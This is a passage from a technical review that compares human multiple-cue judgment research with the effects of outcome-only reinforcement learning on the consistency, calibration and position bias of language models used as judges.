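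If both are right, an unpredictable task will keep misleading people. In one of Castellan's tasks, the best available rule was correct about 82% of the time, so its chance of being correct on ten trials in a row was $.82^{10}$, or roughly 14%. Someone who abandons a rule whenever it fails will repeatedly drop the best one, try something worse, and come back. A regression over 100 such trials could produce weights that are about right on average but a low $R_s$, as with judge A in the earlier example.

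Removing the outcomes should then make people's judgments more consistent, and Brehmer and Lindberg found something close to this in 1971. When 96 high-school students stopped receiving feedback in a task with one cue, the correlation between the cue and their judgments rose. This doesn't fit the explanation perfectly, because the correlation rose as students moved their estimates further for a given change in the cue, not simply because their estimates scattered less.

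In 1973, Connolly and Miklausich added three levels of error to the "correct" answers that participants saw. Performance fell as the errors grew, mainly because cognitive control fell. Of these experiments, theirs is the closest human parallel to training a model on mislabelled pairs.

Brehmer also reported that people become less consistent as the task becomes less predictable. In a 1974 experiment, 128 undergraduates, who learned partly from each other, used the cues less than optimally because they were inconsistent, and they were more inconsistent when predictability was low. But his 1973 experiments with a single cue found no effect of the cue's validity on relative consistency. The pooled data are also mixed. Across all the tasks that Karelaia and Hogarth collected, $R_e$ and $R_s$ correlated at only .08, while in 45 tasks from field studies the correlation was .52. These figures compare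 different studies, with different cues, participants and amounts of practice, so both are weak evidence about what happens to consistency when one experimenter varies predictability and holds the rest fixed.

Noise in the outcomes mostly doesn't justify this inconsistency. For a judge with perfect knowledge in a task with $R_e = .60$, ignoring anything the linear model misses, achievement is .60 if the judge is perfectly consistent and .36 if consistency falls to .60. Noise does justify less extreme estimates, but a judge can make those without becoming less consistent. Inconsistency also lowers accuracy when the judge chooses between two outcomes. In Castellan's task, always predicting the likelier outcome is right on 82% of trials, while predicting it on 82% of trials, to match how often it occurs, is right on only about 70%.

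Inconsistency can be reasonable while a judge is still learning. A person who doesn't yet know the weights ought to revise them, and those revisions show up as inconsistency in a regression over a block of trials. A noisier task takes longer to learn, so it justifies a longer period of revision. It also makes sense to stay alert if the task might change. Peterson, Hammond and Summers swapped the weights of the best and worst cues after 100 trials and gave participants only outcome feedback. The 29 participants, all nurses, didn't get the cues into the new order until the third block of 20 trials after the swap, and they would never have done so without attending to outcomes. If the task stays the same, revisions should shrink as cases accumulate. Inconsistency that persists after hundreds of trials of an unchanging task looks like a failure of control.

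### The pooled results

Karelaia and Hogarth's collection includes 186 tasks in which people had a chance to learn. For most of these tasks, Karelaia and Hogarth could compare the first block of trials with the last. They measured performance as $G R_s$, the part of achievement that depends on the judge and not on how predictable the task is.

| Feedback | Tasks | $G R_s$ in the first block | Gain by the last block |
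|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | .49 | .28 |
| Outcomes | 92 | .53 | .17 |
| The judge's own use of the cues | 25 | .48 | .25 |
| Task information | 19 | .35 | .35 |
| Other | 4 | .54 | .09 |

The gains in the table can't be compared directly, because groups that started lower had more room to improve and the tasks differed in other ways. The larger gain with no feedback than with outcomes therefore doesn't show that people learn more without feedback. Once Karelaia and Hogarth adjusted for these differences, only task information detectably increased the gain in $G R_s$, by about .1. They found no evidence that either outcomes or information about the judge's own use of the cues helped. Task information had no detectable effect on achievement itself.

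A gain of .17 in the product could come from better knowledge ($G$), from greater consistency ($R_s$), or from a large improvement in one that outweighs a decline in the other. The closest thing to separate evidence on each is a comparison between tasks with and without an opportunity to learn. Average $G$ was .85 with it and .70 without, and average $R_s$ was .82 with it and .77 without. Both differences remained after adjusting for predictability and the unmodelled component $C$. Learning improved both, though it seems to have improved knowledge more than consistency.

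This raises the question of what outcome learners are supposed to be less consistent *than*. In the table they rose from .53 to about .70. The classic experiments compared them with people who had task information, and against that standard they did badly. That differs from comparing a judge with itself before and after training, which is what matters if one wants to know whether reward for outcomes makes a language model less consistent. On that comparison the human results point, if anything, towards improvement. (The "before" figures are a bit generous to this reading, or perhaps unfair to it, since learning had already begun in the first block.)

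Hammond and Summers's account, in which judges have good knowledge but imperfect control, also fits simple tasks better than complex ones. In Karelaia and Hogarth's data, knowledge ($G$) averaged .88 and control ($R_s$) about .80 in tasks with two or three cues. With more than three cues, $G$ dropped to .71 while $R_s$ stayed at .81. All the field studies had more than three cues. The bigger loss therefore came from control in the simple tasks but from knowledge in the more realistic ones. A judge reading two long answers also has far more than three cues to weigh.

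Experience doesn't clearly improve the weights judges use. Experts in the same data had an average $G$ of .68 and novices .83, but the difference disappeared after an adjustment for the tasks they faced. After the same adjustment, experts applied their weights more consistently than novices.

Kaufmann and colleagues found much the same among judges who were not learning. They excluded studies with feedback, reasoning that people in everyday work rarely get it, which left 31 studies covering 49 tasks. Corrected only for sampling error, achievement averaged .39, $G$ was .63, $R_s$ was .77 and $R_e$ was .73. Experts had an $R_s$ of .83 and a $G$ of .57, while students had an $R_s$ of .71 and a $G$ of .69. The most extreme results came from four tasks with expert psychologists, who showed a worse version of judge B's pattern, with an $R_s$ of .85 and a $G$ of .17.

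These figures don't show that experience causes consistent mistakes. Only one of the studies gave experts and students the same tasks, so in the others the experts may have faced harder ones. Experience is also not the same as outcome feedback. Physicians, for example, often don't find out whether a diagnosis was right, because the patient goes elsewhere or the diagnosis remains uncertain.

Kaufmann and colleagues mainly aimed to correct the averages for further flaws in the studies, above all unreliable measurement. This raised achievement to .45, $G$ to .77, $R_s$ to .85 and $R_e$ to .81. The correction is hard to interpret here because random variation in a judge's answers lowers $R_s$ but doesn't lower $G$, except by making the judge's weights harder to estimate from a small number of cases. Scaling up $G$ to allow for the judge's unreliability may therefore credit people with knowledge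 they don't have, and scaling up $R_s$ removes some of the inconsistency that the lens model is supposed to measure. The researchers also had no reliability figures for education and psychology, so they assumed .90. The uncorrected averages are therefore a better guide for comparing judges' knowledge with their control.

### When more information didn't help

Castellan's experiment, with 972 students in 32 groups, is the largest of those that seem to contradict the case for cognitive feedback. On each trial a student saw a square or a triangle made of horizontal or vertical bars, and predicted whether an arrow would point left or right. In the first task, the direction of the bars was a good cue and the shape was useless. In the second, both cues were of some use, but the best strategy was still to follow the bars. Every student saw the outcome of every trial. Most groups also saw a five-second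 message every 10 or 20 trials, giving the true weights of the cues, the weights the student had been using, both, or the percentage of correct predictions.

The proportion of correct predictions did not differ systematically between types of feedback, although according to the abstract, every kind of message except the percentage made performance worse. In the last 100 trials of the first task, students who saw only outcomes were right 73.6% of the time, and the groups with messages ranged from 70.4% to 76.9%. The decline reported in the abstract was in a different measure, how often students chose each arrow for a given combination of cues. It appeared mostly in the early trials, and the overall differences between types of feedback were no longer significant in the last third of the experiment. Percentage messages left students further from the best strategy than the other messages did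 in the first task, but closer to it in the second.

A drop in performance after extra feedback would not be unusual. In *The effects of feedback interventions on performance*, Kluger and DeNisi (1996) pooled 607 effects of feedback on many kinds of tasks. Feedback improved performance by .41 standard deviations on average, but more than a third of the effects were negative.

A more serious limitation is that no group received information about the cues without outcomes. If outcomes disturb people who already know the weights, as the 1973 experiment suggests, they would have disturbed everyone in this study. The study tests whether messages add anything to outcomes, but not whether messages could replace outcomes.

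By the last 100 trials of the first task, the students who saw only outcomes had learned to ignore the useless cue. When the bars pointed to one arrow, they chose it 88.6% of the time with one shape and 89.2% with the other. But they went against the bars on about 12% of trials. The bars were right 82% of the time, so following them on 88% of trials should give about 74% correct, almost exactly what the students scored. Following them every time would have given 82%. As a group, the students knew which cue mattered and lost about eight percentage points by not sticking to it. This is probably the clearest example in these studies of knowledge without control after learning from outcomes. But these group averages would look the same if most students followed the bars every time and a few never learned the task.

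Weston, Newell and colleagues (2009), in *The effectiveness of feedback in multiple-cue probability learning*, investigated why extra feedback usually helps when cues and outcomes are quantities but fails, or does harm, when they are categories. In three experiments, they found that it can help with categories too if it lets people work out a cue's *polarity*, meaning which value of the cue goes with which outcome. Castellan's messages didn't let people do this. A student who read that the direction of the bars had a weight of .64 learned that direction mattered, but not whether vertical bars meant left or right. When the cues are quantities, the sign of the correlation shows the polarity.

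Weston and colleagues found that people seemed to use polarity to adopt a linear strategy, adding up the evidence from each cue, although the task was not linear. The feedback helped them find a simple rule that was useful but not quite correct, so better accuracy after cognitive feedback does not prove that people have learned how the task works.

### What inconsistency costs

Goldberg replaced the judge with a linear model of the judge, which psychologists call *bootstrapping*. They use the resulting gain to measure how much inconsistency lowers a judge's accuracy. In Goldberg's data, a model of the average clinical psychologist would score about .31, against .29 for the psychologist, which is a very small improvement for removing all of someone's inconsistency.

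The average gain in Karelaia and Hogarth's collection was larger, with achievement of .55 for the judges and .64 for their models. The gain was .11 for novices and .01 for experts. According to the lens model equation with the average components, inconsistency lowered novices' achievement by about .14, and their unmodelled knowledge raised it by only .01. For experts, inconsistency lowered achievement by about .09, but unmodelled knowledge raised it by .06, apparently because they used valid information that a linear model leaves out. These figures imply gains of about .13 and .03, which differ slightly from .11 and .01 because an average of products is not the product of averages.

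The gain was also larger in predictable tasks and for inconsistent judges, as Camerer had found in 1981. It was .05 when judges had to find or infer the cues themselves and .10 when the experimenter supplied them. Karelaia and Hogarth warn that only new cases can really test a model of a judge, because a regression fits the cases it came from too well, especially when there are few of them. This warning applies to all these figures.

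Kaufmann and colleagues put the average gain from bootstrapping at .07 before their corrections and .23 after. The second number is too high even if their corrections are accepted, because it subtracts the judges' *uncorrected* achievement of .39 from the models' corrected .62. Using the judges' corrected .45 gives .17, which still relies on the doubtful correction of $G$. Before correction, the gain varied by field, from .12 in education to .01 in medicine, and in business the models did worse than the judges by .03. In psychology, where average $G$ was only .38, bootstrapping raised achievement from .22 to .26. The models were perfectly consistent, but they still used the psychologists' weights.

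## What should outcome-only reward do to a model's consistency in theory?

A reinforcement-learning algorithm gets the same kind of right-or-wrong outcomes as Castellan's students, but there is little reason to expect it to respond as they did. In the simplest calculation, it pushes a model towards giving the same verdict every time, even when that verdict is right only most of the time, so repeated runs on the same case should agree more after training. Theory gives much weaker grounds for expecting the model to treat similar cases alike.

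### Two verdicts, one of them right 70% of the time

Suppose a judge model compares answers A and B, and that many of the pairs look alike to it. A is the better answer in 70% of these pairs, and nothing the model can detect separates them from the other 30%. The model says A with probability $p$ and earns 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one. Its expected reward is

$$J(p) = 0.7p + 0.3(1-p) = 0.3 + 0.4p$$

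Expected reward rises linearly with $p$ and is highest at $p = 1$. If A is right 70% of the time, a model that says A on 70% of runs can expect a reward of .58, while one that always says A can expect .70.

Training doesn't set $p$ directly. The model computes a score for each verdict, and the difference between the two scores, the *logit* $z$, determines the probability: $p = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. The slope of expected reward with respect to the logit is

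$$\frac{dJ}{dz} = 0.4\,p(1-p)$$

The slope is .10 at $p = .5$, .036 at $p = .9$ and .004 at $p = .99$. The push towards A weakens as the model becomes more certain, but it never reverses. (GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which for large groups turns the slope into $0.4\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. At $p = .99$ that push is ten times as strong.)

Two runs on the same pair agree with probability $p^2 + (1-p)^2$, which is .50 at $p = .5$, .82 at $p = .9$ and 1 at $p = 1$. Accuracy also rises, from 50% at $p = .5$ to 70% at $p = 1$, but the remaining errors are more likely to repeat across runs. A model at $p = .5$ that gets a pair wrong might get it right on the next run, while a model at $p = 1$ is wrong about the same 30% of pairs every time, so its error-incoherence is zero.

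Many training methods also subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The penalty is a number $\beta$ times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. *RLVF* (2024) restates the general solution, in which the best model multiplies the starting probability of each output by $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is the output's reward, and rescales the results to sum to 1. Here, A's expected reward is 0.4 higher than B's, so training multiplies the odds of A by $e^{0.4/\beta}$.

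| Starting $p$ | Starting agreement between reruns | Best $p$ and agreement, $\beta = 0.1$ | Best $p$ and agreement, $\beta = 0.4$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| .50 | .50 | .98, agreement .96 | .73, agreement .61 |
| .30 | .58 | .96, agreement .92 | .54, agreement .50 |

Agreement rises in three of the four cases. In the fourth, the penalty is heavy and the model starts out favouring the wrong verdict. Training raises its accuracy from 42% to 52%, which leaves it near an even split between the verdicts, where reruns agree least. A drop in agreement can therefore be a sign that training has only partly corrected the model.

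Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, proves a related result for GRPO. With a right-or-wrong reward and a KL penalty, the probability of success settles above its starting value, at a level that depends on that starting value and the penalty weight $\beta$. Several of the experiments below used no KL penalty, so nothing in their objective favoured stopping short of certainty.

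These results concern expected reward, but real training sees only samples. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (Zhou, 2026) points out that training can miss the right output when it is rare. If a model gives the right output 1% of the time, a group of eight runs will not contain it in 92% of cases. A group in which every run is wrong gives no training signal. Meanwhile, updates from other questions keep making the model more certain overall, so the right output may disappear before training rewards it. A judge could settle on the wrong verdict this way, and its reruns would still agree more than before.

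### Why a misleading outcome does less harm

In the human experiments, the suggested cause of inconsistency was that people drop a good rule when it fails. A training algorithm instead adds up the updates from many cases and takes a small step. In the 70% example, a single outcome favours the wrong verdict 30% of the time. In a batch of ten such pairs, most outcomes favour the wrong verdict only about 5% of the time, and in a batch of a hundred they almost never do.

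Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) found in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* that, with 64 to 128 questions in a batch, a question's own outcome accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that question. The rest came from the other questions in the batch, because every question's update changes the same parameters.

They also proved that random label errors shrink the expected update without changing its direction. If each label flips independently with probability $\varepsilon$, below one half, and rewards are centred on the group's average, the expected update is $(1-2\varepsilon)$ times the update from correct labels. If we treat A as the correct label throughout the two-verdict example and the 30% of exceptions as flips, this factor is $1 - 2(0.3) = 0.4$, which is the 0.4 in the slope above.

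However, the mistakes have to be independent. Wilson and colleagues compared training updates from damaged labels with updates from correct ones on a small Qwen model, using a measure that equals 1 when the two point in the same direction. The measure stayed at 1, within sampling error, when they flipped about 20% of the labels at random. It fell to .29 when they flipped the same share by a rule that marked the longest correct responses wrong and the shortest incorrect ones right. When the rule flipped 31%, the measure was −.13, so training would have pushed the model slightly away from the right answers.

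For a judge, this suggests that annotators' careless mistakes should mostly cancel out, though they slow learning, while a regular preference for long answers will teach the model that bias. Neither should make the judge erratic. In people, by contrast, Connolly and Miklausich found that control fell as random errors in the answers grew. The comparison is limited because Wilson and colleagues' full training runs were short and used a single model.

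### Sharpening in trained models

*Entropy* measures how widely a model spreads its probability over possible outputs. *Let It Calm* (Yang, Yang, et al., 2025) defines it for each token, a word or piece of a word, as $H = -\sum_v \pi(v)\log \pi(v)$, where $\pi(v)$ is the probability of token $v$. For a choice between two verdicts, entropy is .69 when the probability of one verdict is $p = .5$ and about .10 when $p = .98$. Entropy often falls during this kind of training, and researchers call this *entropy collapse*.

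*No Free Lunch* (2025) cites an empirical relation that Cui and colleagues found that year between a model's performance $R$ and its entropy $H$: $R = -a e^{H} + b$. On this account, performance improves as the model's outputs become less varied, and levels off at $b - a$ as entropy approaches zero.

The best-known sign of this narrowing comes from comparing one attempt with many. *Pass@k* is the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts at a problem succeeds, which is $1-(1-p)^k$ if each attempt succeeds with probability $p$. If a model solves one problem 50% of the time and another 2% of the time, its average pass@1 is 26% and its average pass@256 is nearly 100%. If training moves the two probabilities to 100% and 0%, average pass@1 rises to 50% but average pass@256 falls to 50%. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) explains published results this way, as a polarisation of success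 probabilities.

*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports the pattern in a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, and Zhou found it in a general model of similar size. *The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) reports it outside mathematics as well, including on a puzzle about counting legs.

| Study and test | One attempt, before → after | Many attempts, before → after |
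|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, MATH-500 | 64.5% → 77.5% | 96.2% → 93.0% (256 attempts) |
| Zhou, Omni-MATH | 10.2% → 25.1% | 69.1% → 68.3% (256 attempts) |
| Wu and colleagues, leg counting | 4% → 28% | 40% → 30% (1,024 attempts) |

Zhou traced the small losses over many attempts in the first two rows to problems that the original model got right less than 10% of the time but could usually solve within 256 attempts. On those problems, training cut success over 256 attempts by 39 percentage points, and the model kept only 19% of its original entropy.

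Longer training lowered pass@256 in Chen and colleagues' experiment. Between the fifth and twentieth pass through the training problems, it fell from 75.2% to 70.6% on two harder tests, while pass@1 barely moved, from 37.3% to 37.7%. Over the whole run, the share of training problems that the model solved in at least seven of eight attempts grew from 16% to 64%.

Pass@k is an awkward measure for judges, because a judge that gives the right verdict even 2% of the time will almost certainly give it at least once in 256 runs. Entropy is closer to a measure of repeatability. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (Kim, Shrestha and colleagues, 2025) sampled 256 responses to each mathematics question before and after training, and found that entropy fell at every level of difficulty. Of the test questions that the original model got right 65 to 128 times, 83% rose above 128 after training.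 Of those it got right one to four times, 17% dropped to zero. The model became more consistent on both groups of questions, whether or not it was converging on the right answer.

Researchers disagree about whether such training only sharpens what a model can already do. Chen and colleagues saw some previously unsolvable problems become solvable. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), a model that went straight from early training to reinforcement learning improved on both pass@1 and pass@32. The disagreement matters less for repeatability than it might seem, because success on a single attempt rises either way.

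Evidence that entropy can go up is more relevant. *Quantile Advantage Estimation* (2025) describes an opposite failure, *entropy explosion*, in which a model becomes so random that noise overwhelms the useful part of each update. In *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (2025), the model tended to become even less certain about the tokens it was least certain about at the start. But a model that is less certain about its words isn't necessarily less certain about its verdicts. Wu and colleagues found that some trained models had higher average entropy per token but lower entropy in their final answers. Such a model varies its wording, and possibly its reasons, while giving more consistent answers.

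All these results come from tasks with checkable answers, mostly mathematics. If they carry over to judging, training should mainly improve control. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) is consistent with this. In its arithmetic experiments, training changed the distribution of final outputs but left the model's internal representations of reasoning errors largely unchanged.

### What a right-or-wrong score doesn't distinguish

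The two-verdict calculation treats a judgment as a single choice, but a judge also chooses its criteria, and outcome-only reward does not score that choice separately. Hong and colleagues examined 102 judge responses and found that the passages naming and defining criteria made up 17% of the text.

Outcome-only reward gives weaker guidance when the criteria are closer in accuracy. Suppose the judge picks one of two criteria, and the first leads to the right verdict in 80% of pairs and the second in 75%. If the judge picks the first with probability $q$, its expected reward is $0.75 + 0.05q$, and the slope is $0.05\,q(1-q)$, an eighth of the slope in the original example. If the training pairs are so easy that both criteria always lead to the same answer, the slope is zero.

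The choice of criterion then tends to drift, because each update still depends on a finite sample and reinforces whichever criterion happened to appear in more of the successful runs. These random differences add up like a random walk, and the judge may well end up with a settled preference for one criterion purely by chance.

Lucky guesses make reward an even less reliable sign of sound reasoning, and they are common when a judge chooses between two answers. Suppose half of a judge's runs reason soundly and reach the right verdict, and the other half reason badly and guess. The guesses are right half the time, so a third of the rewarded runs contain bad reasoning. Training should still favour sound reasoning, because its average reward is 1, against .5 for bad reasoning. But that advantage in reward is only half what it would be if bad reasoning always failed.

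*Enhancing the Outcome Reward-based RL Training of MLLMs with Self-Consistency Sampling* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports signs of this in a model that reads images and text. Training on multiple-choice geometry questions raised the model's accuracy by 5.6 percentage points, compared with 12.0 when it had to produce the answer itself. The researchers also cut its reasoning short at various points and had it continue several times from each. The continuations often ended in different options, so the reasoning up to that point hadn't determined the answer.

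They then added a reward for agreement among those continuations. Average accuracy over six tests rose by 7.7 points with one training algorithm and by 0.9 with GRPO. If rewarding correctness already produced all the useful consistency, the extra reward should have added nothing, which is close to what happened with GRPO.

Rewarding a model for its verdicts can also bias them. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) cites an experiment in which Cheng and colleagues rewarded a model for correct true-or-false verdicts to stop it from simply agreeing with its users. Afterwards, the model called 51.5% of true statements false, up from 38.5%. That looks like level bias, although the percentages alone can't show whether the model made the same mistakes on every run.

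### Certainty about close cases

A model that always says A in the 70% example maximises its reward, but its verdicts no longer show that these were close cases. Ten runs that might have split seven to three before training all agree afterwards, as they would on a pair where A was obviously better.

Stated confidence has a similar problem, because a right-or-wrong reward scores a lucky guess the same as a well-founded correct answer and doesn't penalize a wrong answer more when the model is sure of it. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. They measured its *calibration error*, the average gap between its stated confidence and how often it was right, on that task and six others.

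| | Trained task: accuracy | Trained task: calibration error | Other tasks: accuracy | Other tasks: calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | .53 | 53.3% | .40 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | .37 | 53.9% | .46 |
| With a calibration term added | 62.1% | .03 | 56.2% | .21 |

Calibration got worse on the other tasks, as the researchers expected, but it improved on the task the model was trained for. A model whose stated confidence is always 100% has a calibration error equal to its error rate, and after ordinary training the two match (.37 and 37.0%, .46 and 46.1%). The model had apparently become almost completely confident about everything, and calibration improved on the trained task only because more of its answers were right. Its stated confidence was no better than chance at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement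 Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) likewise found that the more severely entropy collapsed, the worse calibration became.

This is a very steady bias in confidence. The remedy that Damani and colleagues tested doesn't require less repeatable answers either. They had the model state a confidence $c$ and subtracted $(c - \text{correct})^2$ from its reward, where "correct" is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. In the 70% example, the model's best expected reward for saying A is .49, which it gets by reporting $c = .7$. Saying B and reporting .3 earns .09. The difference is still 0.4, so the incentive to say A is as strong as before, and the model is now also rewarded for reporting how close the case was.

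### Steady on each case, uneven across cases

The theory so far counts against the idea that outcome-only reward makes judgments less consistent, if "consistent" means repeatable. But linear consistency, $R_s$, can fall while repeatability rises.

A hypothetical judge scores answers on accuracy and completeness, two unrelated cues that deserve equal weight. Before training, it adds the two cues. Random variation between runs makes up a fifth of the variance in its scores, so its test–retest reliability, $r_{JJ}$, is .80 and its $R_s$ is .89. After training, it scores half the answers on accuracy alone and half on completeness alone. Something irrelevant, such as how the request is worded, determines which cue it uses, so it always uses the same cue for the same answer.

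Every rerun now gives the same score, so $r_{JJ}$ is 1.00 and averaging reruns would not help. But a single set of weights explains only half the variance in the scores, so $R_s$ has dropped to .71. Matching is perfect both before and after, because the judge gives the two cues equal weight on average. With task predictability of .80 and no valid information outside the cues, achievement falls from .72 to .57. The judge would pass any test of repeatability, yet it shows the human pattern of good knowledge and poor control.

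Outcome-only reward should teach a judge to weigh both accuracy and completeness on pairs where they favor different answers, because a less accurate judge earns less reward on those pairs. When the better answer is both more accurate and more complete, a judge that checks only one criterion still earns the full reward of 1. A judge trained mainly on such pairs could learn to decide by whichever criterion came up first, which would make it less accurate later, on harder pairs.

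Unevenness can also come from overfitting. In the two-verdict calculation, the model couldn't tell the pairs apart, but a large model that sees them many times may learn incidental details that identify individual pairs. It can then earn reward by saying B on exactly the 30% where the label is B. If those details lead it to say B on 30% of new pairs, independent of which answer is better, it will be right $.7 \times .7 + .3 \times .3 = 58\%$ of the time. A judge that matches probabilities would have the same accuracy, but this one always gives the same verdict on a given pair.

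Chen and colleagues' training run shows that the conditions for this exist. After the fifth pass, success on the training problems kept rising, from 69% to 77%, while success on new problems stayed at about 72%. They didn't test whether the model treated similar problems differently, and there is less scope for that in mathematics because the problems have definite answers.

How often the criteria conflict in the training pairs may therefore matter more than the number of pairs. Whitehouse and colleagues used distorted requests, which may produce many pairs in which the worse response is worse in several ways at once. A judge learns least from such pairs about how to weigh one criterion against another.

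## How repeatable are language models used as judges?

In theory, rewarding a model for correct verdicts should make its reruns agree more. Researchers have rerun many existing judges and found that some give nearly the same verdicts every time, while others agree with themselves only modestly better than chance. Much of this gap comes from how the researchers set up the reruns and which statistic they used. Some of what they call inconsistency is a steady response to something irrelevant, such as which answer comes first, rather than variation between runs.

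### Measures of repeatability

The simplest measure is *exact agreement*. A researcher runs a judge twice on the same 100 cases, changing nothing, and counts the matching verdicts. If 90 match, exact agreement is 90%.

Agreement of 90% between runs can sound better than it is. In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) describe a task where one of two labels accounts for 95% of the verdicts. Two runs that assigned labels at random in those proportions would agree on .95² + .05² = 90.5% of cases, so 90% agreement is slightly worse than chance.

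*Krippendorff's alpha* corrects for this:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

$D_o$ is the average disagreement between runs on the same case, and $D_e$ is the average disagreement between verdicts drawn at random from all the cases. Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. If the two labels are equally common, $D_e$ is .50, and 90% agreement gives an alpha of 1 − .10/.50 = .80, which researchers often treat as the threshold for good reliability. With the 95–5 split, $D_e$ is .095, and 90% agreement gives an alpha of −.05.

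When the verdicts have an order, such as "A is better", "tie" and "B is better", alpha can count large changes more heavily. If A and B win equally often, a change from A to B counts four times as much as a change from A to a tie. If two runs have the same mean and the same variance $\sigma^2$, this version of alpha equals the test–retest reliability, $r_{JJ}$, because the average squared difference is $2\sigma^2(1-r_{JJ})$ between the runs and $2\sigma^2$ between judgments paired at random. The square root of this reliability is the highest linear consistency ($R_s$ in the lens model) that a single run can have.

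Other tests change something that shouldn't affect the verdict and count how many verdicts change. Swapping the order of the two answers gives the position flip rate. Rewording the judge's instructions without changing their meaning shows how sensitive the judge is to wording.

| Measure | What the researcher changes | What a poor result can mean |
|---|---|---|
| Exact agreement, alpha | Nothing | Variation between runs |
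| Position flips | The order of the answers | Use of an irrelevant cue, variation between runs, or both |
| Sensitivity to rewording | Typos, line breaks or synonyms in the instructions | Use of an irrelevant cue, variation between runs, or both |

### When a flip is bias and when it is noise

If a judge always picks the first answer, swapping the answers changes every verdict but an ordinary rerun changes none, so the changes come from bias. A judge that picks at random also changes half its verdicts after a swap, but this is noise, because it changes just as many on an ordinary rerun.

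Comparing how often verdicts change when the answers are swapped with how often they change on an identical rerun helps to separate the effect of answer order from random variation. If 15% of verdicts change after a swap and 5% change on a rerun, answer order accounts for about 10 percentage points.

Even then, the judge may not favour either position overall. Suppose a judge allows no ties and, across both orders, picks whichever answer comes first for a share $a$ of the pairs and whichever comes second for a share $b$. Its flip rate is $a + b$, and the first position wins $.5 + (a-b)/2$ of the time. If $a$ and $b$ are both .10, a fifth of the pairs flip, but each position wins exactly half the verdicts. Order affects this judge's verdicts in different directions on different pairs. In the lens model, position would have an average weight of zero, and its effect would appear as low linear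 consistency rather than as a constant bias toward one position.

The same reasoning applies to other irrelevant cues. Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard (2026), in *Bias in the Loop*, measured how much code judges varied across reruns separately from how they responded to notes about the code, such as a claim that 90% of developers prefer one answer's style. With the code unchanged, the notes raised accuracy when they favoured the better answer and lowered it when they favoured the worse one, a pattern random variation wouldn't produce. In the largest shift for a GPT-based judge, a note about formatting and trivia cut its accuracy at comparing software tests from 77.5% to 62.5%.

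The effects of small wording changes are harder to interpret. In *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, Choi, Park and colleagues (2026) added typos, line breaks or synonyms to the instructions of seven judges. They estimated an underlying quality for each item and measured how much the spread of quality within each score varied across versions of the instructions, treating variation of up to 10% as acceptable. For the fluency of summaries, the variation was 6% with GPT-4o and 60% with the smaller GPT-4o-mini. None of the seven judges stayed within the 10% limit on every criterion. The researchers set the temperature, which controls randomness in a model's output, to zero and treated the output as deterministic. Hosted models can vary even at that setting, so some of the sensitivity to wording may be variation between runs.

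### Two studies with opposite results

Haldar and Hockenmaier ran three judges three times each on several tasks, including MT-Bench, a benchmark of two-turn conversations in which the judge chooses between two models' responses or declares a tie. On MT-Bench, alpha was .265 for Llama 3.1, .507 for DeepSeek-R1 (here a smaller Qwen model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1) and .563 for Qwen 3. By the square-root rule, Llama 3.1's linear consistency on a single run could not exceed about .51, however sensibly it weighted the cues on average.

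The same judges were more repeatable on SummaC, where they judged whether a summary was factually consistent with its source. Their alphas were .326, .628 and .788. On a third task, scoring summaries from 1 to 5, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen 3 were quite repeatable on coherence and factual consistency, but all three judges were unreliable on fluency. Adding worked examples to the SummaC instructions, or asking for step-by-step reasoning, made almost no difference to repeatability. More runs didn't change the estimates much either.

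In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) found much higher repeatability. They ran 17 judges three to five times on MT-Bench and on JudgeBench, a harder set of 350 pairs in which one answer is objectively correct. Alpha was above .9 for 15 judges on MT-Bench and 10 on JudgeBench, but flip rates ranged from 2.0% to 38.0%. The table shows six of the judges. Its last column is Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement with the correct answers and, like alpha, subtracts the agreement expected by chance.

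| Judge | MT-Bench: alpha | MT-Bench: flips | JudgeBench: alpha | JudgeBench: flips | JudgeBench: kappa with correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | .992 | 18.9% | .979 | 36.7% | .289 |
| GPT-4o-mini | .959 | 12.7% | .896 | 38.0% | .325 |
| GLM-5 | .934 | 9.6% | .840 | 22.7% | .596 |
| GPT-5.4 | .932 | 11.4% | .933 | 10.5% | .606 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | .977 | 3.5% | .978 | 2.0% | .841 |
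| Claude Opus 4.6 | .958 | 3.8% | .974 | 2.2% | .875 |
| Mean of all 17 | .944 | 9.9% | .913 | 17.3% | |

Most of these flips can't be noise. If the two verdicts are equally common, the average JudgeBench alpha of .913 means that rerunning a judge changes its verdict on about 4% of pairs, a quarter of the average flip rate. Rerunning Qwen 3 8B changes its verdict on about 1% of pairs, while swapping the answers changes it on 36.7%.

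Norman and colleagues also measured how far the share of MT-Bench verdicts favoring one position differed from half. This lean was .192 for Qwen 3 8B but only .008 for Claude Sonnet 4, which still flipped on 7.4% of pairs. Claude Sonnet 4's reruns probably disagreed on only 2 or 3%, so order seems to have changed its verdicts in both directions. The leans are best treated as a rough ranking, because Qwen 3 8B's lean is larger than its entire flip rate, and without ties a lean can't exceed half the flip rate. MT-Bench does allow ties, and the two figures come from separate runs, which may explain part of the discrepancy.

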